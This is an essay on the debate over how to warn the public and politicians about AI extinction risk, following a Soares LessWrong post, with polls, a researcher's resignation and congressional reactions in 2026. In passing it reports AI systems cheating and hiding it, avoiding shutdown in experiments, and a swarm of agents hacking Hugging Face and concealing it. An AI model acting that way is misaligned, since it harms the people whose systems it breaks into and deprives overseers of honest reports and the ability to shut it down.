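A commenter with a degree in biomedicine, who had come to LessWrong after the AI warnings of 2023, thought that extinction was the wrong place to begin with ordinary people. In the commenter's view, they hear about it, see that they can't do anything, and set it aside as they do the knowledge that they'll die someday. The commenter suggested starting with lost jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power, because people can see these harms now and a few victories over them might give people enough hope to consider the larger danger.

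Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, replied that they had believed this too but had changed their mind. They had expected recruits to be like people who become vegan for environmental reasons and later accept the moral ones. PauseAI persuaded the organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but there was "literally zero uptake." A few media campaigns about copyright didn't get much attention either.

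The PauseAI organizer didn't know why these efforts had failed, and their failure doesn't show that a warning about extinction would have done better. Nobody tried such a warning on the same 80,000 people, who may not have been looking for a protest to join. The organizer's other reason is more persuasive. Even if the campaign had gained momentum, it would have been "pointed in the wrong direction." An artist who joins over copyright may stop protesting once the companies agree to pay.

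The organizer now wanted extinction to be central to everything PauseAI did, but still wanted the group to address current events. It had recently protested against Google DeepMind for breaking commitments made at an AI summit in Seoul. The organizer doubted that those commitments would decide humanity's fate, but thought the breach was indisputable and a good occasion to protest. The signs, the speeches and even a comic skit all gave extinction as a major reason to care. The biomedicine graduate replied that this had shifted their view slightly.

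Artists and people who fear extinction can still work together. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* recommends that they do so openly, with each side knowing that the other has different motives. Alliances that depend on euphemism tend to break up once somebody works out what it means. Another commenter on Soares's post compared the situation to climate politics, where a person can demand an end to most carbon emissions and also support subsidies for solar power. Supporting a modest measure needn't look suspicious, then, as long as the speaker has also mentioned the bigger fear.

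All this assumes that listeners need preparing. Gabriel Alfour (2026) argued in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most of the public and most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He thinks AI policy groups worry about respectability because they believe their problem is persuading people, when in fact nobody has told people about the risk. Alfour designed a campaign at the advocacy group ControlAI on this principle, so he has a stake in it. If he's right, advocates have little reason to open with deepfakes.

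### Calling AI developers evil

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought Soares hadn't gone far enough. Miller wanted people to condemn those who lead, work at, fund or defend AI companies, and to call them evil. He argued that people pass moral judgment on other people more readily than on abstract risks, and that a parent who said someone was endangering their children but stayed on friendly terms with that person would not be believable. He wanted to ostracize AI developers and later accept them back if they blew the whistle on their former employers.

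Soares's complaint about SB 1047 was that a mild response to a danger makes listeners doubt warnings about it. Miller applied similar reasoning to social life, where many people who fear AI have friends and housemates at the companies building it.

The commenter TsviBT was willing to call a whole field of research evil but objected to calling individuals evil, on the grounds that this escalates the conflict and makes it harder for a person to change their mind gradually. Miller answered that he did want to polarize people. He wrote that a decade of friendly contact had failed and that the companies were paying their staff enough to silence their doubts.

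Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, had joined protests outside AI companies' offices and believed that most people at the big ones were contributing to the worst atrocity in human history. But he didn't think that most of them were evil, because someone can do a terrible thing in one situation and behave decently in nearly every other. He also feared that he might help make someone an outcast and be wrong about their character. Miller accused him of using "gentler euphemisms," a description that doesn't seem to fit the phrase "worst atrocity in human history."

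Two people Miller wanted to shame also replied. Drake Thomas worked at Anthropic on making its models more capable. He believed this work reduced the danger overall, but he put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at about 25%. He thought most AI lab employees ranged from ordinary people with a vague story about doing good to deeply principled ones, and that anyone who met them would find the word "evil" disingenuous. He wrote that working at a tobacco company takes a greater failure of character, even if AI could do far more harm.

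Miller called this special pleading, arguing that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, superintelligence could kill 8 billion, and AI workers have already heard the warnings. When another commenter pointed out that ignorance of the consequences doesn't always excuse people, Thomas conceded that negligence or willful ignorance could be a fair charge.

Boaz Barak said he worked on alignment at OpenAI because he took AI risk very seriously, and he had pre-ordered Soares's book. When he joined the discussion, other commenters were already debating whether "evil" was the right word for Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust. Much of Barak's extended family died in the Holocaust. He found the Nazi comparisons abhorrent and said they did not make him want to talk to the people making them. He also thought that radicals often delay the causes they support, even when they are later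 judged to have been right. Miller, replying to someone else, said moral stigma had helped to end slavery and restrict landmines.

Barak's reaction shows that condemnation can alienate readers inside OpenAI who are already sympathetic. He isn't well placed to say whether it would discourage others from taking jobs there, and nobody in the discussion had evidence on that.

Some campaigners have adopted the tactic anyway. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira interviewed Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, who publicly criticizes people who join the labs. She also accused well-known figures in AI safety, including Yudkowsky and Shapira himself, of selling out. Shapira credited her with shifting the Overton window but asked whether she was losing allies for little benefit.

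Barak had complained to Soares, who could moderate the comments on his own post, about letting the argument run on. Soares ruled that one part of it was squarely on topic, namely whether it's a failure of courage to keep quiet, out of social discomfort, about a belief that pushing AI toward superintelligence is evil. He thought it was a tangent to ask whether people are evil for contributing to harms they don't foresee. The question of whether people at AI companies are evil, taken alone, was in his view drifting toward the kind of controversy that takes over a discussion.

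Soares ruled the question on topic but didn't answer it. His definition of courage implies that the answer is yes, but it doesn't require anyone to share Miller's judgment. Pace thinks that AI workers are committing an atrocity and that most of them aren't evil, and he meets the definition by saying both.

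## What happened after the post, and why

By September 2026, fifteen months after Soares published his essay, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action because AI researchers had warned that their work might kill everyone. This was close to what he had hoped for. But AI had become far more capable since then, and that summer some AI agents had broken into other people's computer systems, so plain speaking deserves only part of the credit. In 2025, Soares and Shlegeris had already argued about how to divide the credit in the comments on the essay on LessWrong.

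### What moved Washington

Shlegeris thought the Overton window in Washington had shifted "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better," which made people more receptive to some of the arguments about AI's dangers and more willing to admit their sympathy. If he was right, advocates would have got a better hearing each year however they made their case.

Soares accepted that this effect was "somewhat real" but doubted that it explained so much. He had found staffers receptive in the summer of 2023. His dinner with the worried official also came before OpenAI announced o3, a model that was much better at reasoning, and before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington with a cheap rival to American models. He wrote that the conversation changed markedly after DeepSeek, but that officials had already been receptive enough to shock onlookers.

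This is weaker than it looks because the summer of 2023 came just after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The staffers had seen a big jump in what AI could do, and Shlegeris could say they listened because of that jump.

Soares also thought that stories of AI misbehaving had contributed at least as much to the shift as gains in ability. His examples were an AI that cheats and then hides it, and experiments in which an AI sometimes avoids being shut down. Misbehavior is hard to separate from ability, though, since an AI has to be fairly capable before it can cheat and hide it. Finally, Soares guessed that much of the shift was due to the people who had spent two years presenting such demonstrations and arguments to members of Congress, and that the blunt ones among them had achieved the most.

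The commenter who had struggled to get the word "extinction" into a government report gave evidence for both sides. In 2023, this person wrote, pushing too hard was counterproductive, and you were lucky to find one sympathetic person among many skeptics. By 2025, entire offices were convinced that human-level AI was coming, and honesty no longer had a downside. The commenter gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that such AI could arrive by 2027. The mainstream press barely covered the series, but everyone in the relevant circles had read it by the end of 2024.

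A frank piece of writing did change minds in Washington, but frank words had failed there a year earlier, so something besides the words had changed. Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to reach superintelligence before China, and an official could finish his essays more worried that the country would lose the race than that racing was dangerous.

Another commenter warned that the Overton window can shift back. In 2019, the climate activist Greta Thunberg could scold world leaders at the United Nations and have an impact, but the commenter thought this was no longer possible.

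### The forecast for 2025

Soares had written that there was "a real chance" that politicians, journalists and the reader's neighbor would be taking the danger of extinction seriously by the end of 2025. This forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because "a real chance" might mean 10% or 60%, and because the forecast depended on his supporters doing their job well.

Soares's book probably hadn't made extinction an ordinary topic of conversation between neighbors by New Year. In 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced a podcast episode about Soares by recalling the warnings of a few years earlier. Since then, according to the introduction, people had started using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties, and "we just stopped talking about the end of the world." Podcast producers like a neat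 contrast, and nobody measured how often people discussed the subject for this one, but it would be an odd way to introduce Soares if his book had made such talk common.

Specialists discussed the book and often disagreed with it. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, published a review by Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The careers organization 80,000 Hours made a video about the book. Its reference page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists critiques by Joe Carlsmith, by Will MacAskill, and, jointly, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose critique is titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom." A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* quoted Clara Collier's critical review from Asterisk magazine.

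A debate is better for Soares than an embarrassed silence, but he had predicted more. In the essay, he took the endorsements as an early sign that people with all sorts of worldviews were "pretty likely to adopt a sensible viewpoint" once they heard real arguments made with conviction. Several well-informed people heard the arguments at book length and weren't convinced.

He did better with governments. *Today might be my last birthday* is an essay by an advocate for stopping the race to superintelligence, who used to think that governments couldn't be sane enough to intervene but had found that some people in them would listen to scientists. The essay credits this to the one-sentence statement of 2023, the book's endorsements and Geoffrey Hinton, who had since won a Nobel Prize. These are mostly reasons to trust the speaker, and a cautious adviser would have welcomed them too.

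A commenter on Soares's post described two ways for people worried about AI to fail. They could speak boldly, attract ridicule and lose the argument. Or they could collect impressive endorsements, make no enemies and be ignored, because every politician was too busy or didn't want to go first. The commenter thought boldness was right in 2025, when hardly anyone was having the argument, even though it made the first failure more likely while making the second less likely.

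### What the polls show

The most useful poll is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, because it compares answers to the same question over three years. The share of American liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Neither Shlegeris's explanation nor Soares's accounts for this gap. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same advances in AI, read about the same incidents and could hear the same blunt warnings. Party politics may explain the difference, since a Republican president was championing the industry. The poll also doesn't show whether concern rose before the book, after it, or over the summer of 2026, because it has only two data points.

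Other polls from that September found widespread fear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) came out in the middle of the month. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone can be concerned about a potential threat without fearing the end of humanity. Views again differed by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

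Soares had argued that substitute concerns are often no more acceptable than the real one. Part of the Quinnipiac poll suggests that they are more acceptable to the general public, though his other objections to substitutes still apply. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others" than about future AI threatening humans. The first worry includes terrorists with bioweapons.

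Fear of extinction also hasn't led most people to want AI development stopped, as MIRI does. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans would like to slow it but not stop it.

The pollsters weren't testing messages, so their results can't show whether plain warnings persuade people better than mild ones. The LessWrong moderator who curated Soares's essay had asked for research on this question, with different audiences and aims. A good test would randomly assign people to receive a plain warning about extinction, a warning about bioweapons, or no warning, then ask them all what they would support. AI progress would be the same for all three groups, so it couldn't explain any difference between them. Even then, ordinary respondents might react differently from a senator who has to defend a vote.

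### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," and that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He gave up his equity in Anthropic, where he had worked for four months.

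Coxon argued that both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He didn't accuse either company of faking that work. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

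This is courage in Soares's sense, since Coxon named the danger that actually worried him and put it first. He had contacted Soares a day or two beforehand, and Soares had advised him to consider organizing his coworkers instead of quitting. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares said on a podcast, as reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). The advice didn't contradict Soares's essay, because organizing coworkers might have been just as frank. But even after thinking about blunt speech for years, Soares couldn't tell which blunt act would work.

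The Associated Press, in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gave a similar figure, but for views. X counts views, and one person can account for several.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

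Hubinger's reply probably mattered a great deal. Politicians could have dismissed Coxon as a young man with a grievance, but they couldn't easily dismiss a senior scientist who was staying at the company. Hubinger's estimate was also far below MIRI's, so he is a good example of someone stating a milder view plainly.

Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) described a broader reaction among lawmakers than earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff had produced, including comments from people who seldom join these debates. Most of those who commented were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee.

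Ted Cruz, who had mocked talk of annihilation in July 2024, went on the television program "The View" and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" that he was drafting with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had already mentioned the bill to Reuters in July, when work on it was well under way, so The News International can't be right that Coxon's resignation brought the three senators together. By the end of September the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Cruz said no committee could take up a bill until after the November election.

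According to The News International, the bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that created catastrophic risks, such as bioweapons and nuclear threats. Cruz had plainly changed his tone, but those examples are close to the ones Soares's dinner companions offered in 2024, which Soares had complained missed the point.

Some politicians understood the warning and rejected it. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," referring to Coxon, and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is better evidence for caution than the second-hand story about someone in Washington who admitted to worrying about superintelligence, because the lawmaker was describing their own reaction. The lawmaker still thought Congress needed a better grip on AI and supported a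 select committee, partly because it would spare their staff from learning the subject.

President Trump wrote on September 14 that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX," as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and signaled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted past the election. Soares had blamed the hostility to SB 1047 on politicians not understanding that the bill was about extinction. Trump understood that the warnings were about extinction and still dismissed them, so stating the danger clearly does not always persuade politicians.

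### Speech or events

Coxon's warning came weeks after the incident that had alarmed Washington most. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and in many cases the agents tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar disclosures about a week apart, and both companies paused some of their tests. Soares said the hack gave him hope because it had shown parts of his argument to the public and, as far as anyone knew, had done no lasting harm.

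It also bears out his 2025 guess that stories of AIs cheating and hiding it would move people. But 700 agents could hack a real company only because AI had become much better at hacking, so Shlegeris can also cite the incident as evidence for his view. Coxon argued partly from AI progress, writing that everyone had watched these systems improve at hacking and other work, and that progress wasn't slowing.

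The timing suggests that speech still added something. The hack happened in July, but the rush of statements from Congress came in September, within days of Coxon's post. But Yudkowsky had been at least as blunt in TIME in 2023, when there was no such incident to point to, and he didn't set off anything like this in Congress. Perhaps neither the incidents nor the warning would have caused this reaction alone, in which case there is no correct way to split the credit between them.

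Politicians and advocates used both. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to have the government evaluate AI systems, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts. Those doubts concerned damage to computer infrastructure, and the sentence did not rely on any claim about extinction.

Two days after Trump's post, a coalition of advocacy groups cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers in a letter to Senate leaders. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). They wrote that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." Groups like these would once have seemed unlikely to sign a letter that used the word "existential." But they asked for binding federal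 standards and independent audits, which is closer to SB 1047 than to anything MIRI wants.

### Drastic remedies

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. Two days after Coxon resigned, Sanders said they would soon propose a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month.

Sanders's bill was the kind Soares had wanted SB 1047 to be, with a remedy in proportion to the danger. It had little chance of a quick vote. Solender reported that the House had only four working days left before the November election when Sanders announced it, and that the Republican leaders who controlled Congress had given no sign of treating AI as urgent. The bill's poor prospects are little evidence of whether frankness works, since the milder Senate bill had stalled too.

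Soares went further in October 2026, on a podcast hosted by Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic. He compared the problem to Iran's uranium enrichment sites, which the United States had bombed. He said he could "imagine being in favor of air strikes on Canadian data centers" if the Canadians were trying to build superintelligence and had a real chance of succeeding.

A commenter on Soares's essay had warned that listeners who hear a very radical demand may conclude that the speaker is a crank and stop listening before the speaker can mention the Nobel laureates. The trouble that followed Yudkowsky's TIME article supports this worry.

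Fortune's account of the podcast treated Soares more gently. Soares had stopped saving for retirement a decade earlier, and Gioino put that in the headline and left the air strikes until near the end. Talk of bombing data centers may have become less shocking after the summer's incidents, or a man who no longer saves for retirement may have made a better story. One article can't show how listeners took the remark, and the CBS poll suggests that many people who share some of his fear would balk at even a peaceful halt.

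Soares's definition of courage allows a speaker to name the problem plainly in a first meeting and leave talk of bombing Canada for a later one. But if a senator asks how to enforce a ban against a country that refuses to comply, Soares would have to give the same answer he gave Thompson.
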